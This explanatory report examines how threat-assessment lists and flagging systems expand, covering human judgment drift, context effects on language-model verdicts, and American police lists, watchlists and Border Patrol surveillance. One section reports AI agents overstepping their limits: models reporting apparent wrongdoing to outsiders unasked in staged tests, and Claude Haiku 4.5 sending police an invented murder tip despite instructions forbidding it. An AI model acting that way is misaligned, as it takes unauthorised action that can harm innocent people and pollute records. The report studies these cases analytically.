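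The likely reason is that people can track both how often they say yes and how often they are wrong. Suppose an analyst misjudges 10% of dangerous people and 10% of harmless ones. If 50 out of 100 files describe dangerous people, the analyst makes five misses and five false alarms. If only ten do, the analyst makes one miss and nine false alarms. An analyst who is told about these errors will notice the false alarms and become stricter. Without that feedback, the analyst notices only that they have been saying yes much less often, and may conclude that they have become too strict.

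Most threat assessment is closer to the version without feedback. Officers get no feedback on the people they did not search (the selective labels problem), and an analyst who adds a name to a watchlist may never learn whether it belonged there. If the database also records flags as confirmed cases, the analyst gets only favourable feedback and has no reason to become stricter.

Lyu and colleagues did not test delayed or partial feedback, which is what an agency could realistically provide. They suggest mixing cases with known answers into an expert's ordinary work and giving immediate feedback on those. This might help, because people who first classified shapes with feedback did not widen the category when the feedback stopped. But feedback also made people miss clear examples, so analysts corrected this way might overlook dangerous people.

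### A small network that shifted the other way

Albrecht and Spektor tested whether software shows the human pattern. They trained a small LSTM, a neural network that carries some memory from one item to the next, to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into a low and a high category. Of the 1,000 training examples, the first 500 were evenly spread, and 90% of the rest came from the low half.

When high numbers were rare, the network put too many numbers in the common category. It labelled only 61% of the high numbers correctly, although 99% of the numbers it labelled high were high. Different settings gave similar results. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that learning from a sequence is probably not enough to produce the human effect, though they tested only one kind of network.

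The LSTM and people may differ less than these results suggest. The LSTM had a label for every training example, and the labelling rule never changed. Its training was therefore more like the half of Lyu and colleagues' experiment in which people received feedback, and those people also leaned towards the common category. A threat model trained on accurate labels might likewise flag too few people when danger is rare. But threat models rarely have accurate labels. The hospital model got worse because the records it learned from included its own false alarms, and the LSTM result doesn't show that a threat model would avoid this problem.

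### Language models and the cases that came before

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while an agency uses it, but its answers also depend on its context, the text of the conversation so far. Companies often run many items through one conversation to save money. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts in the conversation affect later ones, an influence the paper calls the accumulated message effect.

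The experiment covered 12 models from five providers and collected 84,088 answers to three questions: whether a piece of code is ready for use, whether a comment is appropriate, and whether a meal is healthy. Each question had 21 test items, some clearly good, some clearly bad and some borderline. Each model judged each item in a fresh conversation and also after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items. The earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or evenly split. The models judged every item ten times under each condition.

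The average shift was about five percentage points. In 15.3% of comparisons, the model's most common verdict on an item differed from its verdict in a fresh conversation. A mostly negative history changed the answers about one and a half times as much as a mostly positive one. Five earlier items had about as much effect as fifty.

The shift was larger where the model's verdicts were already inconsistent. It averaged 4 points where a model gave the same verdict all ten times in a fresh conversation, and 13.5 points where its verdicts varied most. An agency most needs a consistent standard for its uncertain files.

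The direction of the shift is much less clear than its size. Temkit concludes that a history of verdicts makes models more likely to answer "no". But under the paper's own scoring formula, its figures mean that "yes" became more likely after every kind of history, by 11 points after mostly "no", 5 after mostly "yes", and 10 after an even split. The average is five points because the formula counts a rise in "yes" as positive after a mostly positive history and as negative after the other two. Some of the paper's other results also point towards "yes". For instance, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments every time it saw them alone and approved them every time after a mostly negative history. The study is therefore good evidence that earlier cases affect later verdicts, but it doesn't show whether an agency's model would become harsher or more lenient as it worked through threat files.

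The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. About 7% of the answers contained no clear "yes" or "no", and the effect would almost vanish if all of them were counted against it. Larger models from the same company usually shifted less, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the largest tested from OpenAI and Anthropic, still shifted by about four points.

Temkit's remedy is to start a fresh conversation for each item, which costs more but removes the earlier cases altogether. Where that is too expensive, Temkit recommends mixing items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no", although some bias remains. If an agency used a language model to grade Owen's file, his grade could depend on whose files the model had processed just before his. An auditor who read only the instructions and the weights would miss the problem, because both would be exactly the ones the agency had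 approved. Human analysts can't start fresh for each case, so an agency would have to control the order and mix of their cases instead.

### AI agents that report people unasked

In all these experiments, somebody chose the question and supplied the cases. But AI agents, which can send emails and fill in forms, may come across apparent wrongdoing while doing something else and report it without being asked. Such an agent would trigger action against a person without a human decision, which is one of the conditions for an autonomous threat system. It would also apply a standard that the agency using it had never written down.

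This behaviour attracted attention in May 2025, when Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4 described it. The developer Theo Browne built a test called SnitchBench to look for the same behaviour in other companies' models. Willison (2025) discusses the test in *How often do LLMs snitch?* and concludes that the behaviour was more common than people had assumed. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* covers a wider range of staged misconduct. How often agents reported it to outsiders varied greatly between model families, and also depended on their instructions and the complexity of their task.

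*Why Did My Model Do That?* gives figures for one scenario, in which an agent working on a funding email has access to a legal review that describes surveillance. Kimi K2.5 reported the surveillance in 65% of runs, while DeepSeek v3.2 never did. Kimi's rate fell to zero when the researchers replaced the review with a mundane document, which shows that it was responding to the document's content. The mundane document does not test how often an agent reports innocent conduct that looks bad, which would be more useful to know for threat assessment.

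Some of this behaviour is also milder than the word "whistleblowing" suggests. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a staged test in which Claude Opus 4.5 assisted a fictional safety team at Anthropic and found conflicting results in a safety evaluation. It raised them with team members and then emailed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a conscientious employee might have done.

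Rates from staged tests are a poor guide to how often agents will report people in ordinary use. Anthropic warns that the researchers in its staged audits deliberately searched for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models. A lower rate in another model may only mean that nobody found the scenario that would lead it to report someone. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

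On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic had told the model to complete tasks on random websites, one of which had a form for tips about the killing. The instructions also prohibited submitting anything destructive, according to an AFP report quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026).

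The incident is weak evidence that agents will start picking out suspects, because the model was trying to complete a form and had not concluded that anybody was dangerous. It is better evidence that a false tip can remain in police records. This one stayed there for ten weeks before Anthropic found it in its own test logs, and a scoring system that used tips as data could have counted it as genuine.

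### From dots to dangerous people

The human experiments have a clear advantage over records of real lists because the researchers controlled how common the threatening faces were, so they know that officials' policies and changes in crime did not cause the shift. But judging a face shown for half a second is very different from assessing a threat file. Analysts usually have written criteria and time to think, and a wrong decision can have serious consequences. Training may matter too. Lyu and colleagues cite a study of fingerprint examiners, who became stricter when matches were rare and they received feedback, but showed no shift without it.

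The experiments with dots also did not involve fear. In *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, people used the goods they saw to work out which of two imaginary factories they were visiting. Those who felt threatened needed less evidence to conclude that they were in the one they did not want to be in. After a terrorist attack, fear might therefore lead analysts to widen their idea of danger, just when a rise in serious cases was pushing them to narrow it. These experiments cannot establish which effect would be stronger.

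Rarity does not always lead to more flags. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* reports that people missed rare targets more often than common ones, and that this was equally true of threatening targets. An agency's analysts could plausibly make both errors, overlooking a real warning sign in a long file and exaggerating an ambiguous one in a short summary.

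Comment moderation seems to be the closest substitute for threat assessment, since a model reads text and decides whether it is acceptable, but it may understate the problem. In Temkit's experiment, the effect was weakest and least certain for comments and strongest for code, where five human raters also agreed least about which items were borderline. Whether a person is dangerous is probably at least as vague a question as whether code is ready for use, so a model grading threat files might shift more than one moderating comments. This is a guess based on three kinds of task, but an agency could easily test it by grading the same files in different orders.

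The evidence justifies checking whether human analysts' standards drift, but it is too weak to assume that they do. The most worrying possibility is that drift in people and changes in software reinforce each other. If an agency lowers its software's threshold, more mild cases will reach its analysts, and serious ones will make up a smaller share of what they read. The Harvard students began to see threats in harmless faces under the same conditions. The analysts might then confirm many of the extra flags, and the agency would conclude from this that the lower threshold was right.

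## Police lists and terrorist watchlists that grew

Nobody has run an experiment like the Harvard ones on a real list of dangerous people, so the evidence on why these lists grow is scattered across inspectors' reports, official orders and testimony. Three American lists are fairly well documented: Chicago's Strategic Subject List, the Los Angeles police's chronic offender lists, and the federal terrorist watchlist. The federal watchlist may be changing again under National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), President Trump's September 2025 order on domestic terrorism.

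### Chicago

In 2012 the Chicago police began using statistical models to predict who would shoot someone or be shot in the next 18 months. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions with $3.8 million in federal grants. The first five produced the Strategic Subject List, and the sixth, which replaced it in January 2019, sorted people into tiers. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that several senior officers told the inspectors the scores' only purpose was to help choose people for a programme that connected those at risk with social services.

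The models scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, whether or not the arrest was for violence. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. These could include someone whose only arrest was for speeding. Gunshot victims with no arrests were left out because the police gave identification numbers to people they arrested but not to victims. Part of the criteria therefore came from how the police kept records. The total also reflects how many people Chicago arrested more than how many the model rated as high-risk.

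The fifth version used eight inputs: how often a person had been the victim of a shooting, how often they had been the victim of a serious assault, their age at their latest arrest, the trend in their involvement in crime, their records of weapons, violent and drug arrests, and their gang affiliation. Younger people scored higher. A teenager with two gunshot wounds and one drug arrest could therefore get a high score with no arrest for violence. This makes sense for a model meant to identify future victims, but an officer who saw only the score could easily mistake the teenager for a gunman. One intelligence officer told the inspectors that everyone with a score was a gang member, and a district commander said about 95% were, but the figure in the department's own data was 16%.

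Later versions of Chicago's threat score used less data, although Stanley had predicted in 2016 that such scores would use more data and serve more purposes. Version 3 counted how often the police had arrested someone together with other people at risk, but Version 5 did not. Version 6 also dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation.

The score did, however, come to serve more purposes. District commanders could use it as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. The department also made the scores part of its strategy against gangs. From March 2015 officers wrote scores into arrest reports, and in July 2015 the department agreed to share them with the county sheriff's office. Prosecutors sometimes received them in case records. Emails to the mayor's office about the previous day's shootings sometimes mentioned whether the victim or the offender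 had a score. Even under the social-services programme, people who received a visit or notice could face harsher charges if the police arrested them again.

Officials had a reason for most of these steps. According to the order behind it, the prosecution programme aimed to find repeat offenders prone to violent gang crime, and the sheriff used the scores partly for a voluntary programme that taught people in custody to manage anger and resolve conflicts. But nobody supervised the result. All sworn officers could look up the scores, whatever their duties, and senior technical staff wrongly told the inspectors that no outside agency had access.

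The software had very little to do with this spread. Nobody recalculated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so no feedback loop could have raised them. But the freeze also meant that people who went four years without an arrest kept their scores, when under the system's own rules they should have dropped off the list.

Feedback is more plausible before the freeze. If a high score led officers to watch someone more closely and arrest them, the next version could have counted that arrest. The inspectors did not test for this, and nobody evaluated Versions 2 to 5. The RAND Corporation evaluated the first version, but the police were already using the fifth by the time its study came out.

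The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after the federal money ran out. It would have struggled to continue alone, because as late as August it had not obtained the model from the university.

### Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, people did most of the work that a statistical model did in Chicago. The Chronic Offender Program, the part of Operation LASER that dealt with individuals, began in the city's Newton area in September 2011. Analysts read arrest reports and the cards officers filled in after stopping someone, picked out people with links to violence or guns, and added up each person's points. The 12 people with the most points in each police area went on its list.

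The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes a narrower formula than the one the programme is known for. The formula added one point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years. No document defined the phrase, but police staff told the inspectors that it meant a stop whose written account involved a gun. If analysts followed that definition, most routine stops added no points.

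In 2017 the department changed two of the other rules. Instead of adding a flat five points for a violent record and five for any earlier handgun arrest, analysts now added five points for every violent-crime arrest and every gun incident in the past two years. Someone with three recent violent-crime arrests now got 15 points for them instead of five, while someone whose only violent crime was ten years old lost five points. As far as the guidance shows, recent arrests counted even if they never led to a conviction.

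None of this could make the list longer, because each area listed its 12 highest scorers, however many points they had. The list grew because the department extended the programme to more areas. Newton was the only area until 2015, when three more joined, and another four followed in each of the next three years, raising the minimum from 12 people to 192. From 2017 each area also had to name five to ten back-ups. A quiet area had to list as many chronic offenders as a violent one, so the number of points that made a person "chronic" depended partly on where they were.

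The department added the first three areas because they had a lot of violent crime the year before. It also had an encouraging result from Newton, where homicides fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, according to the research firm that helped design the programme.

A stop could still raise the chance of another stop. Once an analyst put a man on the list, the area could issue a bulletin with his photograph, address and vehicles, which officers would see at roll call and on their car computers. The programme's guidance suggested that officers who saw him might stop him, interview him and let him go. If the resulting card mentioned a gun, he gained a point, which made him more likely to stay in the top 12 and on the bulletin. The approved wording for the bulletins included a warning that they were not grounds for a stop, but one area's bulletins told officers to stop the person, and later versions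 told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

From the records, this loop appears to have been weak for most people. When the department suspended the database in August 2018, it listed 637 people, of whom 234 were active. Almost 30% had no updates on file. Stops made up 14% of the 2,250 updates, and in most cases the inspectors could not tell whether the programme had prompted them. When they looked closely at the 14 people with the most updates, they could trace only 12 face-to-face contacts to the programme. Most people with itemised scores had fewer than five points from contacts, but a few had between 20 and 45. A person would need nine violent-crime arrests to get 45 points from arrests alone. The loop could have kept those few on the list for years.

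Officers who ignored the formula probably mattered more. The inspectors visited eight areas and found that five accepted informal suggestions from officers about whom to list. Three of those five worked out the person's points afterwards to complete the entry, and two of the eight areas didn't use points at all. The database contained 112 people with a score of zero. Three areas listed people who had been arrested only for property crimes, although the programme was supposed to be about violence and guns. The inspectors thought some areas had good reasons for adapting the programme, but found that nobody at headquarters was checking who was listed.

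The suspension followed a public meeting in July 2018 at which civil-liberties groups spoke. The department first planned to revise the programme by removing the points for contacts and gang membership and the minimum number of names. In April 2019 the police chief, Michel Moore, decided to scrap the programme. Police Magazine (2019) attributed his decision to criticism from the audit and privacy groups. Moore wrote in a memo that the department would not use programmes that failed to produce results, according to Audacy's *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program* (2019).

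### The terrorist watchlist

The federal watchlist is much larger than either police list, and far less of it is public. According to CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people* (2023), it held about 120,000 people when it began in December 2003 and 1.16 million in 2017, the last publicly confirmed total. Based on its investigation, CBS estimated that the list had grown to about 2 million people by the end of 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024) repeats that estimate but attributes it to the media, because the centre that runs the list does not publish its size.

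In *Secretive Watchlisting Center Executing NSPM-7*, the journalist Klippenstein gives a total of only about 1.1 million for January 2025, when Trump returned to office. If both figures are right, the list shrank by almost half in about a year. That is possible, since the FBI told CBS that it had started to require more identifying information and would remove people whose files contained too little information. The two totals may also measure different things. There is good evidence that the list grew almost tenfold up to 2017, but not that it later doubled.

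A person can be listed on "reasonable suspicion" of involvement in terrorism, which is much less than proof. An agency nominates someone, analysts at the FBI or the National Counterterrorism Center check the nomination, and the screening centre reviews it again. Russ Travers, who helped create the list, told CBS that being on it means only that some agency thinks a person "needs a closer look". Officials defend the list's size by pointing out that most people on it are foreigners and that it serves as an early warning system.

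A list like this can grow even if nobody relaxes the standard. Agencies add names as part of their daily work, but somebody has to go back to an old file to remove one. Officials told CBS that they did not have enough staff to review every file regularly, and Travers was sure that many of the people listed had died. Mistakes can also last for years. One Stanford doctoral student fought in court for nine years before the FBI admitted that an agent had ticked the wrong box.

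The watchlist also has a feedback loop. The Congressional Research Service notes that what an agency learns from screening someone on the list can go back into the list. For example, a border officer might question a listed traveller and write down who was with them, and an analyst might later nominate that companion for the list. People would make each of those decisions, but the first listing would have made the second more likely. There are no public figures on how many entries began this way.

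The 2025 expansion is easier to explain. The Trump administration designated eight drug cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations, and in March the Terrorist Screening Center became the Threat Screening Center. In the announcement reproduced in Punjab Outlook's *The Terrorist Screening Center Changes Name to the Threat Screening Center*, FBI director Kash Patel said that the watchlist would expand to include members of these groups, and gave border security and safer communities as the reasons. Klippenstein's article about NSPM-7, a memorandum Trump signed six months after the announcement, quotes "We're expanding the watchlist" but omits the rest of Patel's sentence, about cartels and gangs, so readers could think he meant domestic radicals.

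Joe Kent, then director of the National Counterterrorism Center, said the center had added more than 35,000 people to the watchlist by October 2025 (Power 107, *Feds prevent 6,525 known, suspected terrorists from entering US*). That is about 3% of a list of 1.1 million. They were not necessarily all cartel members, and the government may already have known of some of them, because it had a separate list of about 40,000 people linked to organised crime. This is still a clear case of criteria expansion, because a cartel smuggler could become a suspected terrorist without doing anything different after the government changed the cartel's legal status.

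### Memorandum 7 and its indicators

Trump signed NSPM-7 on 25 September 2025, after the murder of the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk. The memorandum, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025), justifies a new strategy by citing that murder, two attempts on Trump's life, a shooting at an ICE facility in Dallas, and an increase of more than 1,000% in attacks on ICE officers. It attributes such violence to organised campaigns in the name of "anti-fascism". The "common threads" it lists include anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism and anti-Christianity, extremism on migration, race and gender, and hostility towards people with traditional views on family, religion and morality.

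That passage is background and does not make it an offence to hold any of these views. A later clause, which has more practical force, requires the attorney general to identify "behaviors, fact patterns, recurrent motivations, or other indicia" shared by organisations that coordinate political violence, so that investigators can find potential violence before it happens. It also makes politically motivated trespass, civil disorder, rioting, assault and threats of violence domestic terrorism priorities.

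Beliefs make poor indicators because so many peaceful people share them. Suppose that one in ten of 260 million American adults holds at least one of the listed views, that 1,000 people are planning political violence, and that all 1,000 hold such a view. The indicator would flag 26 million people, only one in 26,000 of whom would be planning violence. Investigators could narrow the group by also looking at conduct, but they would then be relying almost entirely on conduct to find the people planning violence.

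The most detailed public account of what happened next, *Failure to Protect*, is hostile to the policy. The Democratic minority of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee produced it in July 2026. It reports that Attorney General Pam Bondi sent instructions to prosecutors and federal police agencies in December 2025. Agencies had two weeks to give the FBI all their files related to antifa. The FBI also had to review five years of incidents for possible terrorism, including the publication of officers' personal details and interference with federal employees. Officials can therefore apply the new criteria to conduct that their predecessors had already examined and classified differently. According to the free-speech organisation FIRE, Bondi also asked the FBI for a list of "groups or entities" whose acts may amount to domestic terrorism.

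The FBI's 2027 budget request describes an NSPM-7 Joint Mission Center, staffed by ten agencies and meant to identify networks "proactively". The Senate report argues that these efforts divert investigators from deadlier threats. It accepts that far-left violence rose slightly in 2025 but says it remains far below the level of violence from the far right and foreign terrorists.

It is much less clear whether any of this has added people to the watchlist. NSPM-7 does not mention the watchlist or any software, and the list already covered domestic terrorism before Trump signed the memorandum. The number of investigations was also already growing. Nine days before the signing, Patel told Congress that the FBI had 1,700 open domestic terrorism cases, and Klippenstein reports that Patel also described a 300% increase.

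Citing unnamed sources, the journalist Klippenstein reports in *Trump's NSPM-7 Alarms Law Firms While Congress Is Silent* that a domestic terrorism watchlist of about 5,000 US citizens would probably double within months. No official figure confirms the size or the increase, and Klippenstein's other reporting complicates the claim. In that reporting, government documents showed fewer than 6,000 citizens and permanent residents on the whole terrorist watchlist. An unnamed intelligence official said most of them were Muslims suspected of wanting to carry out lone attacks, and called the idea of a separate list of purely domestic radicals "basically wrong". In 2026, Klippenstein wrote in *FBI's New Political Pre-Crime Center* that the domestic list was growing, but cited only the earlier article.

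ICE denies keeping a database of domestic terrorists, but its then acting director, Todd Lyons, told a member of Congress in an April 2026 letter that it collects information on people who allegedly threaten or obstruct its officers. According to the Senate report that describes the letter, ICE keeps this information even if it does not arrest the people involved, and can share it with other agencies that have a "need to know". An agency could therefore build something much like a watchlist without anyone formally nominating a name.

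### What software contributed

Officials made nearly all the recorded expansions. They found new uses for Chicago's scores, extended the Los Angeles programme to new areas, and added cartel members to the terrorist watchlist. Some of the others resulted from neglect, as when Chicago stopped updating its scores. The Los Angeles contact point came closest to expansion by software, but people wrote that rule and analysts applied it.

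This is weaker evidence against software than it may seem, because the records are least complete where its effects would show up. Without an evaluation of the middle versions of Chicago's model, nobody can tell whether retraining made it harsher. The Los Angeles database did not record when people became active or inactive, so the inspectors could not tell how long anyone had been on the list. The detailed criteria for the terrorist watchlist are secret.

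Even a complete record would not establish why officials acted as they did. Los Angeles expanded its programme after a violent year, and the watchlist was a response to the attacks of September 2001, so some of the growth may have been a reasonable reaction to real danger. Testing that would require comparing these cases with similar places that faced the same danger but had no list. These cases are also unlikely to be typical, because inspectors general rarely review lists that stay small and cause no trouble.

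Both police programmes ended, which shows that officials could still stop them. Stopping them was fairly easy, because in Chicago the grant ran out and in Los Angeles the analysts only had to stop adding up points. Neither system could retrain itself or dispatch officers, so these cases are a poor guide to how hard it would be to stop one that could.

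## Current American and British systems that flag people nobody had suspected

The lists in Chicago and Los Angeles mostly held people the police had already arrested or stopped, but the US Border Patrol looks for suspects among everyone who drives past its cameras, including people nobody has ever suspected of anything. The fullest account of how it does this is an Associated Press investigation, Tau and Burke's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025), which draws on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of court and government records.

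### How a journey becomes suspicious

Roadside cameras photograph number plates, and software converts each picture into text with a location attached. The system can then check the plate against "hot lists" of vehicles already being sought. An algorithm also analyzes a vehicle's origin, destination and route, and it can flag an unusual "pattern of life" for a person to inspect. This is how drivers with no history come to the agency's attention.

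The Border Patrol chose its own signs of suspicion, which include driving on backcountry roads, using a rental car, making a short trip to the border region and seeming to avoid the agency's checkpoints. One former official compared the programme to how agents used to work in the field, developing hunches about smugglers' routes and then finding a legal reason to pull someone over.

All of these signs have innocent explanations. Suppose 20,000 people a month drive from Houston to the border region and back within a day or two, many of them to work in the oil fields, and 20 of them are smuggling. If the software flags everyone who makes the trip, one flag in a thousand is correct. Flagging only those in rental cars helps only to the extent that smugglers rent cars more often than oil workers do.

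Nobody outside the agency can say whether the software changes its own criteria. Tau and Burke could not find out how it defines a quick turnaround or an odd route. Agents may have written a fixed rule, such as a return trip within 24 hours, which only an agent can change, or the software may learn what is usual from the journeys on file, in which case its definition can change without anyone deciding that it should. The ACLU of Maine also notes how little the public knows about the algorithms, and describes intelligence staff watching the data for movements they consider suspicious. People and software may both be picking out cars, at different stages or in different parts of the country.

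### From a smuggling route to the Michigan–Indiana border

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, got authorisation for a domestic plate-reader programme in 2017, and the programme's reach has since grown. The policy document said that hidden cameras could watch a smuggling route for a set period and that the agency would remove them when the investigation ended or the smuggling stopped. But some became permanent. In October 2025 an AP photographer visited more than two dozen sites named in Arizona permit applications and found most of the hidden equipment still there, often inside the orange and yellow barrels that usually mark roadworks.

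The Border Patrol usually works within 100 miles of the border, but AP found one of the cameras near Phoenix, more than 120 miles from Mexico, several around Detroit, and one placed to capture traffic heading from Michigan towards Chicago. CBP says the law allows the Border Patrol to operate anywhere in the United States.

The Border Patrol can also use the Drug Enforcement Administration's national network of licence-plate readers, and in 2020 it gained authority to use systems sold by private companies. Through one of these companies, Flock Safety, it had access for a time to at least 1,600 readers in 22 states. Flock said in 2025 that it had paused the arrangement. A federal grant programme, Operation Stonegarden, helps local police buy readers, which the Border Patrol connects to its own computers. The programme gave out $342 million over four years for equipment and overtime, and in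 2025 Congress allocated $450 million for the next four.

Officials took all these steps, and each was a criteria expansion because it enlarged the population the system scans. If a rule flags one journey in 10,000, doubling the number of journeys recorded doubles the number of drivers flagged as suspicious, even if the rule and the driving stay the same. The 2017 document set a limit on this growth by saying the covert cameras would come down, but nobody seems to have enforced it.

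OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that after the investigation appeared, Senator Edward Markey wrote to ask the agency how it used the readers. CBP told AP that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework", federal law and the constitution govern the programme, and that it uses the readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks. It declined to describe specific uses, citing national security.

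### One reason on paper and another in the group chat

The Border Patrol often asks local police to make the stop. Officers call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops, because the local officer gives the driver an ordinary traffic reason for the stop and conceals the federal tip.

In February 2025, a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. Gutierrez Lugo drove for a small company that carries furniture and clothes to families in Mexico. The Border Patrol had requested the stop and said his truck might contain contraband. The officer and the federal agents who joined him found none, but the officer arrested Gutierrez Lugo on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers, who usually paid in cash. Prosecutors never charged Gutierrez Lugo and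 eventually gave up trying to seize the cash, the truck and the trailer. The employer estimates he spent $20,000 on lawyers.

Alek Schott's case has gone furthest in court. Schott, who sells equipment to pipeline companies, was driving home to Houston in March 2022 after a night in Carrizo Springs, about 80 miles from Mexico. Joel Babb, a Bexar County sheriff's deputy, pulled him over for supposedly drifting across the line at the edge of the road. According to *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search*, a page by the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represents him, Schott refused a search, so Babb called for a drug-sniffing dog. The dog jumped up at the truck a split second after its handler gestured upwards. Three officers then searched the truck for nearly 40 minutes and found nothing.

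Schott's own dashboard camera showed that he had not drifted. On 28 September 2026, after deliberating for three hours, a federal jury found the county liable and awarded him $76, according to Townhall's *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff’s Illegal AI Spying Scheme* (2026). Putman (2026), in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, explains that the verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation never happened and that the stop came from a county policy or custom.

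Schott sued the county, its sheriff and two deputies, so the jury did not decide whether the Border Patrol's programme is lawful, although Townhall's headline makes this sound like a ruling against AI. It is also unclear whether software chose him. Babb said the tip came over WhatsApp from a man he knew only as "Kiki", who he believed worked at a federal intelligence centre in Laredo. The tip was based partly on Schott having dropped a woman off at a hotel, which is hard to learn from number plates alone and suggests that a person had looked into the trip. In more than 70 pages of messages from the same WhatsApp group in mid-2025, federal agents and Texas deputies traded tips that were often based on little more than someone's quick drive to the border and back.

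The verdict may also help fewer drivers than it seems to. The US Supreme Court allows police to stop someone for a real traffic violation even if their real reason is something else. If Schott had touched the line, he would have had a much weaker case against the stop itself. Babb said in his deposition that under the Texas traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

Secrecy makes mistakes hard to find. Babb testified that his written reports referred to these tips as "subsequent to prior knowledge", and former officials told AP that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details about its hidden readers. A driver who thinks he was stopped for speeding has no reason to complain about a wrong flag. An inspector who later wanted to count wrong flags would need some other record to connect each speeding warning to the tip behind it.

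This matters for the confirmation condition in the test for autonomy, because nobody has published whether the results of stops return to the Border Patrol's software. If they do, some of those results will be wrong. Deputies wrote in their reports that they had found traces of drugs in Schott's truck, according to an account that Townhall quotes, although their body cameras showed no such find. A database built from such reports would count Schott's stop as a success, though it is one of the programme's best-documented failures.

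### Eighty-five per cent or none

A former agent who worked on the programme in California told AP that it found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. Another former official, from a different sector, knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate patterns.

Both could be telling the truth. The first may have counted stops he chose himself after checking other information, while the second excluded any stop that had another reason. In that case the 85% measures an experienced agent using software, and the software's flags alone could be much less accurate. The 85% also leaves out the drivers he chose not to stop, some of whom may have been smuggling.

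Babb gave a very different impression at the roadside, telling Schott after the search that "nine times out of ten, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers took this as an admission that most of the unit's searches find nothing, though Babb may only have been trying to calm an annoyed driver. For comparison, Texas police carried out searches in 379,680 traffic stops in 2022 and found contraband in fewer than half, according to the Institute for Justice. A true rate of 85% would be impressive, and CBP could support the claim by publishing the number of flags, stops and seizures without revealing where its cameras are.

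The evidence is better on the action condition. The algorithm passes unusual patterns to a person, federal agents decide whether to send a tip, and a local officer makes the stop. At least two people could therefore refuse. But the officer usually knows very little about why the car is suspicious, so he has little reason to use his authority to refuse.

### The analyst and the bank records

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that the Border Patrol also looks for suspects in financial records. The agency's previously undisclosed Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams pass information to local police so that officers can stop people who are not suspected of any particular crime.

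The known example is Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana in May. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, a Border Patrol analyst looked through restricted databases, saw "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", and read Olson's criminal history. The analyst sent this to a Montana Highway Patrol sergeant, who stopped Olson and gave an obstructed number plate as the reason. Officers tested Olson's blood and charged him with driving under the influence. Prosecutors later added a charge of possessing marijuana with intent to distribute.

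Outsiders can't tell whether software or an analyst first picked out Olson, because CBP refuses to discuss its methods, data sources or criteria. The teams' name suggests software that predicts crime, and Laperruque lists them among the ways that police use AI to choose targets "algorithmically". The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* quotes documents from Olson's case that describe a more traditional investigation, in which the analyst writes about reviewing databases and the sergeant writes that the analyst "had identified a vehicle" with signs of drug trafficking. Software may have ranked thousands of people first and put Olson near the top, or the analyst may equally have started with Olson's car or his record and looked up his finances afterwards.

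On the available evidence, one person chose Olson and another stopped him. The teams do not meet the action condition in the one case on record. It is not known whether any software the teams use changes its criteria or learns from the outcome of stops. Even without software that learns, an analyst with access to many databases can greatly expand the criteria, because nobody outside the agency knows which financial habits he regards as typical of drug dealers.

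Police found cannabis when they stopped Olson, so the agency could call the flag correct. But the find is weak evidence for the financial indicator, because the analyst had also read his criminal history. According to The New Republic, the cannabis came from Olson's job at a licensed farm in California, and such a job might itself produce suspicious-looking payments. The case became public because the charges produced documents. Someone whom the police stopped on a similar tip and let go would have known only the stated reason for the stop, a dirty number plate.

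404 Media identified teams near Spokane, toward the Canadian border, and near Laredo, on the Mexican border. Customs and Border Protection has 20 sectors, including these two, and would not say whether the other 18 have teams.

### ELITE and the address on the map

404 Media's *‘ELITE’* describes how the Palantir tool maps people whom ICE might deport, so that immigration officers can find places where many of them may live. Selecting a person brings up a photograph, a date of birth, an immigration number, a last known address and an "address confidence score" between 0 and 100, IBTimes UK reports. The address data come from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

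ELITE's map has a filter for "Criminality", but its score only estimates how likely an address is to be correct. A grandmother who has lived in the same flat for 20 years could score 95, while a convicted murderer who moves every month could score 30. An officer who wanted to find as many people as possible would visit the grandmother first. The score can therefore determine which people officers confront, even though it does not measure how dangerous they are.

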